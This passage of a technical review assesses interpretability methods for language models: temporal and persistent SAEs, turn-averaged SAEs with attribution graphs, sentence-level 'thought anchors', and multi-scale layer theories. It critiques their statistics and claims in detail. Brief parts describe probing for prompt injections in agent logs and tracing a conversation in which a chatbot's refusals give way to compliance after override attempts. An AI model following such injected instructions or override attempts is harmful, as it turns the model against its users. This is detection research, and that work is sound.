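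The learned values of λ stay far below the limit. Training on sequences of 512 tokens raised the 95th percentile in Pythia only to 0.50, a half-life of one token, so short training sequences do not explain the low values. Larger models have somewhat slower features, but the median λ in Pythia-12B was still 0.34, a half-life of less than one token.

By these figures, a "slow" feature has a memory of a few words. The published examples also seem inconsistent with the distribution, since three of the five "slowest 1%" features for Pythia have λ below 0.39, although the 95th percentile is 0.44. A slow feature can still follow a topic for a page because it keeps firing. In one text that joined four subjects, the slow features' activations were barely more similar within a subject (0.17) than across subjects (0.14). For their accumulated states, the difference was 0.57. The features probably fire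 intermittently on related words, and the running average persists between firings.

λ therefore measures how much memory the SAE has to add, which can be little even when the model keeps the information for a long time. If a topic is easy to read from every hidden state, for example, the encoder can detect it each time without memory. Still, Luo and colleagues found that features with higher λ also had signals that lasted longer in the hidden states.

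### What the slow features predict

To test what the slow features contain, Luo and colleagues joined passages from different MMLU subjects and trained a probe to name the subject at each token. They compared Persistent SAEs with ordinary ones, and with ordinary ones whose activations they had averaged over time afterwards. The scores for Gemma run from 0.5 for guessing to 1:

| Features | Probe on 1% of features | Probe on all features | Variance explained |
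|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK averaged with λ = 0.9, random order | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25–33% |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.56 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 1%, about 160 features, predict the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary, and the method found them without any subject labels. This is the best evidence that sorting by timescale is useful. Luo and colleagues also say that the Persistent SAE beats every form of averaging afterwards, but with all the features, the plain average does better, at 0.91 against 0.83. The plain average is worse at reconstruction because it forces one slow rate on every feature, which destroys most of the detail about individual words. Much of the information about the subject seems to come from averaging itself, as it did with BERT's lowest frequency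 band. The Persistent SAE adds to this by concentrating that information in a few features while keeping the rest of the hidden state.

A more practical test concerned prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an AI agent to follow. Gemma read records of an agent's work, and a probe learned to detect an injection from the features at the end of the suspicious text. Fast features and ordinary SAEs worked best at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow features kept more of the signal. A feature with a half-life of eight tokens would retain almost none of its original state by then. Unless some slow features have much longer half-lives than the published examples, later tokens must have reactivated them, so Gemma's own hidden states still contained the information.

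Luo and colleagues then tested a direction built from the slow features by pushing Gemma's hidden state along it just before the model answered whether the record contained an injection. This shifted the answer towards "yes" more than directions from the other SAEs did. The direction therefore affects the output, but the experiment can't show that Gemma keeps a running average of its own, because the accumulated state h(t) exists only in the SAE.

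### Who decides the timescales

| | What the designer fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Two groups, their sizes, and the distance between paired tokens | Which features each group contains |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Two parts, one of them computed by attention | How much each earlier token counts |
| Persistent SAE | Exponential decay and an upper limit | The decay rate of each feature |

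Temporal SAEs leave the least to be learned from the data, and their ablations show that the choice of pairs and group sizes changes what the features contain. Temporal Feature Analysis has no fixed range, because attention can reach back to any token, but it still splits every hidden state into exactly two parts. Persistent SAEs leave the most to be learned, with a separate rate for each of 16,384 features. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one rate for the whole dictionary, it settled at 0.04, which is almost no memory, so slow features appear only if rates can differ between features.

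The designer nonetheless assumes exponential decay, which fits the measurements poorly. In natural documents, persistence falls fast and then levels off, and about a quarter of its initial value remains after 64 tokens. Exponential decay with λ = 0.918 would leave about half a percent.

None of the three methods yields a group of features for each linguistic level. Bhalla and colleagues suggest separate groups for tokens, sentences, paragraphs and books, but leave that to future work because each extra group requires more memory and computation. The rates in a Persistent SAE vary continuously, with no visible gap between words and passages, and the researchers chose the top 1% as the cut-off for "slow".

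### Does slow mean semantic?

Bhalla and colleagues equate slow features with semantics and fast features with syntax. The earlier results with frequency filters showed that a feature's timescale is not the same as its linguistic level, so this claim needs evidence from semantic and syntactic labels.

| Method | Labels for meaning and context | Labels for grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Subject of an exam question, identity of the question | Part of speech |
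| Temporal Feature Analysis | Event in a story, speaker in a chat | Subject, verb and object in garden-path sentences |
| Persistent SAE | Subject of an exam question, presence of an injection | Broad token categories such as nouns and conjunctions |

Identifying the subject of an exam question is a narrow test of semantics, because vocabulary alone can reveal the subject. For example, the words "polynomial" and "abelian group" are enough to show that a passage is about algebra. The subject also stays constant over a whole passage, and such labels favour slow features for the same reason that they favoured slow filters in BERT.

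Some of the studies' own results also conflict with equating slow features with meaning and fast features with syntax. The fast features in Persistent SAEs fire most often at nouns, which carry a good deal of meaning. Temporal SAEs spread parts of speech evenly over both groups of features. If Lubana and colleagues are right about garden-path sentences, the slow part of the hidden state contains syntactic structure.

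No experiment in the three papers tested discourse relations. The story events come closest, but they show only where one episode ends and the next begins, not whether one caused the other. Luo and colleagues found that slow features fire more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, which would be consistent with these features helping to link clauses. But their conjunction category includes both the "but" that opposes two clauses and the "and" in "bread and butter". In a set of chatbot replies, Bhalla and colleagues found a Temporal SAE feature described as "transition words and phrases", which they treat mainly as a sign that a reply is long.

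A direct test of whether slow features carry discourse information would keep the topic fixed and change the relation between clauses. Sentences with "while" would suit this test because the word can signal either time or contrast. A probe could be trained to distinguish the two relations from the slow features at the end of the second clause, using many pairs of sentences matched for subject matter and vocabulary. Success would show that slow features carry discourse information, and failure would suggest that they carry little beyond the topic.

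## Features and attribution graphs for whole passages

A slow feature still has a separate activation at every token, so describing a page of text takes tens of thousands of activations. Explaining how features combine to produce an output takes much more data, because researchers must also trace the connections between features. One way to shorten the description is to assign a single set of features to a larger unit, such as a sentence or a whole turn in a conversation.

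### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph maps the steps a model takes to produce one output token for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feedforward network's output from the network's input instead of rebuilding a hidden state. The transcoder's features then replace the network's neurons.

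The graph has four kinds of node: tokens in the prompt, features active at a particular token and layer, candidate output tokens, and errors, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to predict. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. This helps to make the effects linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input.

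Suppose a model has read "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is", and a late feature promotes the word "closed". With invented features and numbers, its incoming edges might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canteen", at "canteen" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Contrast, at "but" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Food, at "hungry" | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Errors | | | 0.2 |
| Total input | | | 1.7 |

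A graph like this would answer a cross-level question by quantifying how much a discourse feature affects a word choice. The worked examples in *Circuit Tracing* cover acronyms, sports facts and addition. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for instance, features for the last three words feed features for their initials, which together promote "DAG". Suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicts. More generally, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

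Fixing the attention weights seriously limits the use of attribution graphs for studying discourse. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Distant clauses can affect each other only through attention, so a graph of the sentence about Bob might show that information travelled from "but" without showing why.

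### How the graph grows with the text

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) includes an example of a 351-token chatbot answer. With 128 active features per token, the answer has 351 × 128 = 44,928 activations in a single layer. Using one set of features for the whole answer would reduce this to 128.

The difference in edges is far greater. Features can influence others at the same token or at later ones, so 351 tokens make 61,776 pairs of positions. Each pair allows 128 × 128 connections, which gives about a billion possible edges from one layer to a later one. One set of features for the whole answer gives 16,384 possible edges. Most of the billion would be negligible, but a program has to compute them or find a way to rule them out.

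Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Even so, a pruned graph for a short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead use a language model to group features based on their descriptions. On two-step questions about capitals, the model found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Grouping makes a graph easier to read, but the program must compute the full graph first.

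Grouping features is necessary partly because they tend to be narrower than the concepts researchers have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They conclude that interpretability probably needs a hierarchical method in which broad and narrow features coexist.

### One set of features for a whole turn

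A turn is one message from the user or the chatbot. Der and colleagues average the hidden states x_t over the |T| tokens of a turn and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ x_t

The average of a turn's hidden states has the same number of dimensions as a single hidden state, so the SAE needs no changes. Averaging acts as a low-pass filter, keeping mainly what persists across the turn. Temporal SAEs instead encode each token separately.

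Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. One pass over the data gave 1.58 million averaged turns, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary SAE.

The 351-token answer is an outline for a blog post about car safety. Its turn-averaged features include "structured outlines with Roman numeral hierarchical sections", car repair advice and regulatory compliance. Der and colleagues also summed each feature's activations in an ordinary SAE over all the tokens and took the 128 features with the largest sums. These included outline markers and "the word 'design' and its inflected forms", but nothing specific to cars. They picked this example by hand for its clear contrast, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

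Der and colleagues also give the example of the wrong answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95". One of its turn-averaged features is described as "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", and they say that the features identify the answer as incorrect. But chatbots may get such puzzles wrong so often that a feature for the puzzle looks like a feature for the error. Giving the model the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish these explanations.

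### Reading the error table

Der and colleagues measure reconstruction by the size of the error relative to the size of the original:

error = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1.

| SAE | Error on averaged turns | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
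| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does well on averages, but its score of 1.799 on tokens is worse than returning zeros. It has learned to represent only averages, which are very different from the hidden state of a single word. The ordinary SAE does well on tokens and worse on averages, though the gap is smaller. A researcher therefore can't train an SAE on tokens and apply it to averages, or the reverse.

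The columns are not comparable. Averages contain less detail and are probably easier to rebuild, so the 0.097 doesn't mean that the SAE captures turns better than the ordinary SAE captures tokens. The formula also divides by the full size of the hidden state rather than by its variance, so any component that all texts share makes the error look smaller.

### Combining turns and tokens

The other two rows of the table come from attempts to cover both units. The decoupled version splits each hidden state into the turn's average and what is left:

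x_t = x̄ + (x_t − x̄)

One SAE learns the average over a turn and another learns each token's remainder, both with 64 active features. The split is exact, which suits a joint analysis, but it breaks the causal link between the two sets of features. For example, a neuron might have the values 3, 1, 3, 1 over a four-token turn, so its average is 2 and its remainders are 1, −1, 1, −1. If removing a turn feature lowers every value by 1, the neuron becomes 2, 0, 2, 0. The average falls to 1, but the remainders stay the same. The token SAE therefore receives the same input as before, and its features would show no effect, however much the turn feature mattered.

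Strictly, this argument applies only at the layer where the change is made. Later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently at each token, which would alter the remainders there. Der and colleagues nonetheless treat the two sets as causally disconnected and prefer the nested version.

The nested SAE has one encoder and one decoder for all its features. Half of the features form an inner group, and training minimises the sum of two errors:

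loss = Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

All the features together must reconstruct each token, while the inner group alone must reconstruct the average. α is set to 1. Because every feature is computed from the same hidden state, removing an inner feature can change the outer ones. The error rises slightly, from 0.097 to 0.116 on turns and from 0.162 to 0.167 on tokens.

The nested SAE could therefore support both joint and cross-level analysis, at least for spans, but Der and colleagues report no experiment that traces an effect from turn features to token features or back. In their tests, they encode every token separately and don't distinguish the inner group from the outer one. One could test for such an effect by strengthening an inner feature at an early layer, such as one for formal style, and measuring which outer features for particular words change at a later layer.

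### Which features describe a turn better?

Der and colleagues compared the SAEs on 2,000 held-out turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. To measure coverage, Claude first summarized each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, structure and intended audience, then chose which of two lists of feature descriptions matched the summary more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged features in 87.9% of these comparisons.

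The methods ranked differently when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the feature descriptions. With the best list from the ordinary SAE, which ranked features by their highest activation at any token, the judge was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 73.9% for turn-averaged features and 10% for guessing. One would expect this if averaging keeps a text's general character but loses the details that make it unique.

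The coverage result depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. Nearly all the headings describe the text as a whole, and the researchers told Claude not to quote or paraphrase it, so features for particular words had little chance to count. In a separate check, the turn-averaged features' win rate ranged from 49.1% to 83.1% across four settings for the judge. The lowest figure came from writing the start of Claude Sonnet's answer for it, a common way to control the format, and Der and colleagues discarded that setting as unreliable. Turn-averaged features also scored higher on a measure that doesn't use a judge, the similarity between the descriptions and the summaries, but only by 0.663 to 0.647.

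Two of the 24 headings, structure and rhetorical strategy, nearly describe discourse. The published scores combine all the headings, so they don't show whether turn-averaged features are any better at capturing how a text's parts relate.

### Attribution graphs for turns

Der and colleagues then built attribution graphs with one node per feature, turn and layer, using SAEs at four layers. They estimate that a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes, against 128,000 with a node for every token. The edge from feature A to feature B is an average over the source turn:

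W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σ a(A, t) × (d_A · g_t)

Here a(A, t) is A's activation at token t, d_A is A's direction, and g_t is the gradient of B's average input with respect to the hidden state at t. For a turn-averaged feature, a(A, t) is the same at every token.

In one test, the model received twelve paragraphs of instructions followed by a question chosen to involve one of them. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" involves the paragraph about showing one's working. That paragraph had 7.0% of the influence on the answer, compared with 6.2% for a neutral question. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The gains were nearly identical with ordinary and nested SAEs, so this test gives no reason to prefer turn-averaged features. Such small gains are also hard to judge without knowing how much the other paragraphs' shares changed.

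The main example is a 14-turn conversation in which the chatbot first refuses requests, then complies, and finally repeats itself. Even with turn-averaged features, the full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which the researchers assembled a small graph by hand. This graph leads from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through one for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive text. With ordinary features, the path led to chemical names and "JSON". The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one conversation and a path the researchers chose.

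They also ran more systematic tests on 300 conversations. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, they added a small vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target. The edge nearly always predicted the direction of the change, although this is easier for strong edges than for typical ones. It predicted the size less well, and worse still in longer conversations. A perfect match was impossible because the added vector was the same size for every feature, while the edge also depends on how active the feature was. Turn-averaged features had the weakest correlations of the three types.

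Two other scores measure how much of the computation the features cover. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors, with influential nodes given more weight. Replacement is the share of paths from prompt to output that don't pass through errors. At every conversation length, the nested SAE scored highest on both, the ordinary SAE second and the turn-averaged SAE lowest. The turn-averaged graph is therefore easier to read partly because it leaves out more of the computation, and the nested SAE looks like the better basis for tracing effects.

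### What averaging loses

Averaging a passage's hidden states discards their order. Word order can still affect the average, because the model uses it to compute each hidden state. But if an essay argues for a claim and then against it, features for both arguments may be active without indicating which argument came last.

Averaging also weakens the effect of a single decisive word. If a response occurs only at "but", averaging over the 351-token answer divides it by 351, and the contrast remains only if later hidden states carry it too. Averaging an edge over a turn can also cancel positive effects against negative ones, as Haklay and colleagues found for circuits that ignore position. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, limits these problems by identifying the important features at each position before adding up their effects.

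Giving every token equal weight is questionable too, since models don't spread information evenly across tokens. Der and colleagues cite findings that the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, and that the last token of a name holds most of the information about the person or thing named. An average over a 20-token sentence gives that full stop a weight of one twentieth. Der and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

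Averaging preserves a passage's topic better than its other information. Der and colleagues applied their SAE to documents about 150 times longer than its typical training text, including a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics. The features covered graphics, programming and academic writing. They also included "video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which suggests that some features track subjects that often occur together rather than the paper's content.

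Shorter chunks should lose less information. *Beyond Token Scale* varies chunk length and compares three training goals: rebuilding a chunk's average, predicting the next chunk's average, and doing both. For the comparison, the model processes the two chunks separately, with no attention between them. Predicting the next chunk should favour information the two share, such as topic, over details found only in the first.

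### Sentences as the unit

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the sentence as their unit of analysis and do not average hidden states in their main method. They study reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, produced one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

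To find out how much a sentence matters, they cut the response just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They do the same from just after it, so that the sentence stays in. Many of the new continuations begin with a close paraphrase of the missing sentence, which would hide its importance, so they keep only those that begin with something different. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the divergence between the two sets of final answers:

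importance = Σ p(answer without) × log [p(answer without) / p(answer with)]

Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations that include the sentence and in 30% of those that don't, and answers "20" in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2) = 0.84 bits. It would be zero if the model answered "19" equally often in both cases.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal, and from there it usually reaches the right answer, 19. An older method, which involves interrupting the model and making it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

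Across the responses, sentences that make a plan or express doubt ("Wait…") had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. The older method had ranked calculations highest. A smaller model based on Llama gave similar results, but the evidence comes from only ten problems in one subject. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 14,400 continuations for a response of average length.

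Bogdan and colleagues looked for a counterpart inside the model by averaging attention between every pair of sentences. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Sentences that get more attention from these heads tend to have more effect on later sentences, but the rank correlation averages only 0.22. Sentences that check a result get a lot of attention but have little counterfactual importance. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive.

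Removing heads gives some causal evidence. The model solved 64.1% of a set of problems normally, 27.7% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, and 37.3% without 512 other heads from the same layers. The difference between the two removals is statistically significant, but 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads. With 256 heads removed, the difference was only about four percentage points.

The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. The resulting map of dependencies between sentences resembles a discourse graph, but building it required no theory of discourse relations. It agreed only modestly with the map from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

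Attribution graphs can also be built for whole sentences. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits only at selected tokens of a model's reasoning and combines them into a compact graph for each sentence. This keeps some connection to individual words, which the sentence-level methods in *Thought Anchors* lack. For example, when a sentence that begins with "Wait" changes the course of a solution, resampling the whole sentence cannot show whether the doubt it expresses caused the change or the word "Wait" alone would have been enough.

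## Two frameworks that claim to cover every level

Zhang and Dong criticise single-scale methods in two preprints, and in each they propose a framework meant to cover every scale. *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory* treats writing as a series of choices that runs from topic down to words. In *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment*, they look for the same scales in the geometry of hidden states and learn mappings between the scales. Both frameworks treat a model's early layers as "local", its middle layers as "intermediate" and its late layers as "global".

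In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) replaced the first preprint's experiments and followed the submission rules of COLM 2026, a language modelling conference. They do not mention an acceptance. The second preprint has circulated under two titles. The original versions of the two preprints report the same intervention results, so any weakness in those results affects both.

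### A chain of choices

Let C be the prompt, G the global content of a text, I the structure that links its sentences, and L its word choices. The probability of all three is:

p(G, I, L | C) = p(G | C) × p(I | G, C) × p(L | G, I, C)

A writer might choose a story about hunger, then a contrast, then the words "canteen" and "closed". The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three variables, so no experiment could contradict it. The testable claim is that late layers carry G, middle layers I and early layers L.

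In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also offered a proof that a text shares the least information with G, more with I and the most with L, in a ratio of about 1 : log n : n for n tokens. The proof only orders upper limits on these quantities. This doesn't establish the order of the quantities themselves, because one with a limit of 10 bits can still be smaller than one with a limit of 5.

### Where one scale ends and the next begins

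Zhang and Dong divide the layers using three measurements. Attention span is the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. If a head puts weight 0.5 on the current token, 0.3 on the one before and 0.2 on one ten tokens back, its span is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.3 tokens. Mutual information estimates how much the hidden states of one layer reveal about those of another. Probes test each layer on tasks chosen for each scale, such as parts of speech, whether one sentence follows another, and topic. The boundary score at a layer adds up the changes from that layer to the next:

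boundary score = 0.4 × change in span + 0.4 × change in mutual information + 0.2 × change in probe accuracy

The two highest-scoring layers become the boundaries, so every model is split into three groups, even one that changes smoothly from bottom to top. The boundaries moved by less than half a layer between datasets, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that there are three scales. The weights are also uncertain, since another passage in the same appendix lists weights of 0.4 for the probes and 0.2 for mutual information.

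The label "global" overstates how much text the last group covers. In GPT-2, the average span rises from 12.5 tokens in the first layer to 36.2 in the last, which is a sentence or two in texts that average around 300 tokens.

### Layer counts that do not fit the models

The layer table in *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* does not match the stated model sizes:

| Model | Stated parameters | Last layer in the table | Layers in a model of that size |
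|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 12 | 48 |
| BERT | 340 million | 12 | 24 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 12 | 24 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 6 | 24 in each of two stacks |

Arithmetic confirms the mismatch for GPT-2. A layer with hidden states of d numbers has about 12d² parameters, 4d² for attention and 8d² for the feedforward network. The 12-layer GPT-2 has d = 768, which gives 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million parameters, or about 124 million with the vocabulary table. The 48-layer version has d = 1,600 and about 1.5 billion parameters.

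The most likely explanation is that Zhang and Dong ran the smallest or second-smallest versions and reported the sizes of the largest. The six-layer T5 has about 60 million parameters, so the paper would overstate its size by a factor of about 180. The measurements could still be sound, but they would apply to much smaller models than the paper claims.

### Do the interventions affect one scale at a time?

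Zhang and Dong then altered the hidden states of each layer group in GPT-2, BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual model. They shifted the states, scaled them up or down, added noise, or changed the attention weights. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured lexical diversity, sentence count, sentence length, grammatical depth, coherence and sentiment. They conclude that local layers control word choice, intermediate layers control sentence structure, and global layers control discourse.

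If that were so, lexical diversity should respond mainly to changes in the local layers. These are the significant effects on it in GPT-2:

| Intervention | Local | Intermediate | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | +7.27% | Not listed | +7.39% |
| Shrink | +5.62% | +5.84% | +6.78% |
| Shift | Not listed | +6.60% | Not listed |
| Change attention | Not listed | +4.55% | Not listed |

Lexical diversity rises by similar amounts at every scale, and the largest increase follows a change to the global layers. Zhang and Dong rely on Cliff's delta rather than the size of the increase. Delta is the probability that a value from the altered runs exceeds one from the normal runs, minus the probability of the reverse. Amplifying the local layers gives a delta of 0.342, and amplifying the global layers gives 0.232. Shrinking them gives nearly equal deltas, 0.276 for local and 0.272 for global. Zhang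 and Dong do not test whether any of these differences between scales is reliable.

The results also contradict the conclusion that researchers can edit word choice without disturbing coherence. Shrinking GPT-2's local layers raised lexical diversity and significantly lowered coherence in the same experiment.

The evidence is better for the intermediate layers. Amplifying them raised the number of sentences by 25%, shortened sentences by 19% and made their grammatical structure 11% shallower, and none of the effects listed for the other two groups in GPT-2 involves these measures. But the three changes may be a single change, because in a text of fixed length, 25% more sentences makes each sentence 20% shorter on average, and shorter sentences tend to have shallower structure.

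### How many effects would chance produce?

Three models, three scales, four interventions and six measures make 216 tests, of which about 11 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The full results table counts amplifying and shrinking separately, which makes 270 tests, of which 13 or 14 would fall below that threshold by chance. The first version of *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory* lists eight significant effects in its main text, *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* lists ten, and the appendix of each lists 22. All four lists include only effects with p below 0.05 and an absolute delta above 0.10.

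In the appendix, Zhang and Dong report a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If the printed p-values include this correction, only about one of the 22 effects should be false. If they don't, none of the effects would pass the usual procedure, which requires the k-th smallest of 270 p-values to be at most 0.05 × k/270. The smallest printed value is 0.003, against a limit of about 0.0002, and the 22nd is 0.046, against a limit of about 0.004.

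Each model accounts for 90 tests, so chance alone would produce 4 or 5 p-values below 0.05. GPT-2 has 16, while BERT and XLM-R have 3 each. The additional filter on effect size removes some of these results, and the tests are not independent, but almost all the evidence that these interventions have a systematic effect comes from GPT-2.

### Manifolds and the mappings between them

A manifold is a smooth shape of any dimension, such as a curve or the surface of a ball. Zhang and Dong propose that the hidden states at each of three scales lie on a separate manifold, with the local manifold inside the intermediate one and the intermediate one inside the global one. They also state that the local manifold has the most dimensions and the global one the fewest. These statements contradict each other, because a manifold cannot fit inside one with fewer dimensions, just as a solid ball cannot fit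 inside a flat sheet. Reversing the nesting would remove the contradiction, but the experiments measure neither the nesting nor the dimensions.

The division of layers into three groups has a similar problem. It appears as a theorem in the main text but as an assumption in the appendix.

The framework then learns two mappings, f_GI from global to intermediate states and f_IL from intermediate to local ones. Its loss has three terms:

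loss = 0.1 × geometric loss + 0.1 × information loss + 0.01 × curvature penalty

geometric loss = ‖f_GI(h_G) − h_I‖² + ‖f_IL(h_I) − h_L‖²

information loss = −I(h_G; f_GI(h_G)) − I(h_I; f_IL(h_I))

Here h_G, h_I and h_L are the hidden states of the three groups, and I( ; ) is mutual information. The geometric term brings each mapped state close to its target. The information term compares each mapping's output only with the mapping's input, so a mapping that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this term perfectly without revealing anything about the other scale.

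The results for the global-to-intermediate mapping show this. KL divergence measures how far the mapped states are from their targets, so lower is better:

| Terms in the loss | KL, GPT-2 | KL, BERT | Mutual information, GPT-2 | Mutual information, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,955 | 403 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| All three | 33 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 2.89 |
| Geometric only, weight 0.3 | 57 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 2.55 |
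| Information only | 57,000 | 3,008 | 1.37 | 0.03 |

In GPT-2, training on the information term alone gives the highest mutual information in the table and the worst match to the target. In BERT, the geometric term alone matches the target better than all three terms together, which contradicts the claim that combining them is essential.

Zhang and Dong describe a 99% reduction in KL divergence as near-perfect alignment of the scales, but they compare against a system that wasn't trained to align anything. Each layer also only adds to the hidden state, so one layer's state should be fairly easy to predict from another's. A fairer control would train the same mappings between groups of layers cut at arbitrary points. If those groups aligned equally well, the result would not depend on semantic scales.

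Zhang and Dong also train a classifier for each scale, which they say encourages the model to learn representations at all three. If this training changed the model's own parameters, the alignment describes a model they had adapted to their theory.

They acknowledge that the independence assumptions hold only approximately, that the boundaries may differ in medical or legal text, and that the alignment scores may not fully capture meaning.

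### The rewritten theory

The revision by Zhang and colleagues is more careful. They now call their argument for exactly two boundaries heuristic and describe the three labels as descriptions added afterwards. They also withdraw an earlier assumption about how a similarity measure relates to mutual information. The experiments use eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and layer counts that fit those sizes.

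For each pair of neighbouring layers, they measure how much the geometry of the hidden states, the accuracy of seven probes and the attention patterns change. They combine the three signals with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 and treat peaks as boundaries. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data. Some of the results are:

| Model | Layers | First boundary (95% interval) | Second boundary (95% interval) |
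|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 (2–24) | 23 (8–30) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 (3–62) | 55 (16–76) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 (3–23) | 12 (9–30) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 (2–2) | 9 (6–8) |

In seven of the eight models, the intervals cover more than half the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gradual transitions rather than a fault in the method. That is possible, but gradual transitions are hard to reconcile with the discrete boundaries the theory predicts. Even in Qwen1.5-14B, the only model with narrow intervals, the second boundary lies outside its interval. In Llama-3-70B, the first boundary is at layers 3, 3 and 4 when the three signals are used separately, but at layer 28 when they are combined.

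The difference between model families is the best result. The first boundary comes 31–41% of the way through the Llama models and 5–25% of the way through the Qwen models. If the positions were random, two groups of four would separate this cleanly only about 3% of the time. But the families also differ in training data, so the design cannot show that architecture is the cause. The first version of the theory predicted 25–33% for models that read left to right, and only two of the eight models fall in that range.

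The theory fits the model families too easily, because it predicts stable boundaries if architecture has a strong influence and scattered ones if the influence is weak. Llama's boundaries are stable and Qwen's are scattered, and Zhang and colleagues count both as confirmation. They propose a stricter procedure, which classifies a new family from a few models and then predicts the rest, but they have not yet applied it.

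They also added random noise to each group of layers while the models wrote. If the labels were right, noise in the local layers should cause the most grammatical errors. It did in three of the eight models, but the intermediate layers were the most sensitive in three others, and the global layers were in the remaining two. In Llama-2-13B, noise in the local layers raised the average number of errors per text from 0.33 to 13.18, while in Llama-3-70B, noise in the global layers raised it from 0.25 to 12.16.

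The experiment's headline figure is that local layers are 493 times as sensitive in the most sensitive Llama model as in the least sensitive Qwen model. The two families overlap, since Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.137 and Llama-3-70B scores 0.090. Within the Qwen family alone, sensitivity varies about 46-fold.

Differences in the size of the hidden states could explain part of the variation. In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) found that the average distance between two tokens' hidden states reaches about 600 in a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues added noise with a length of about 3 to each late layer of that model, so it is unsurprising that those layers hardly reacted. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's states would make the comparison fairer.

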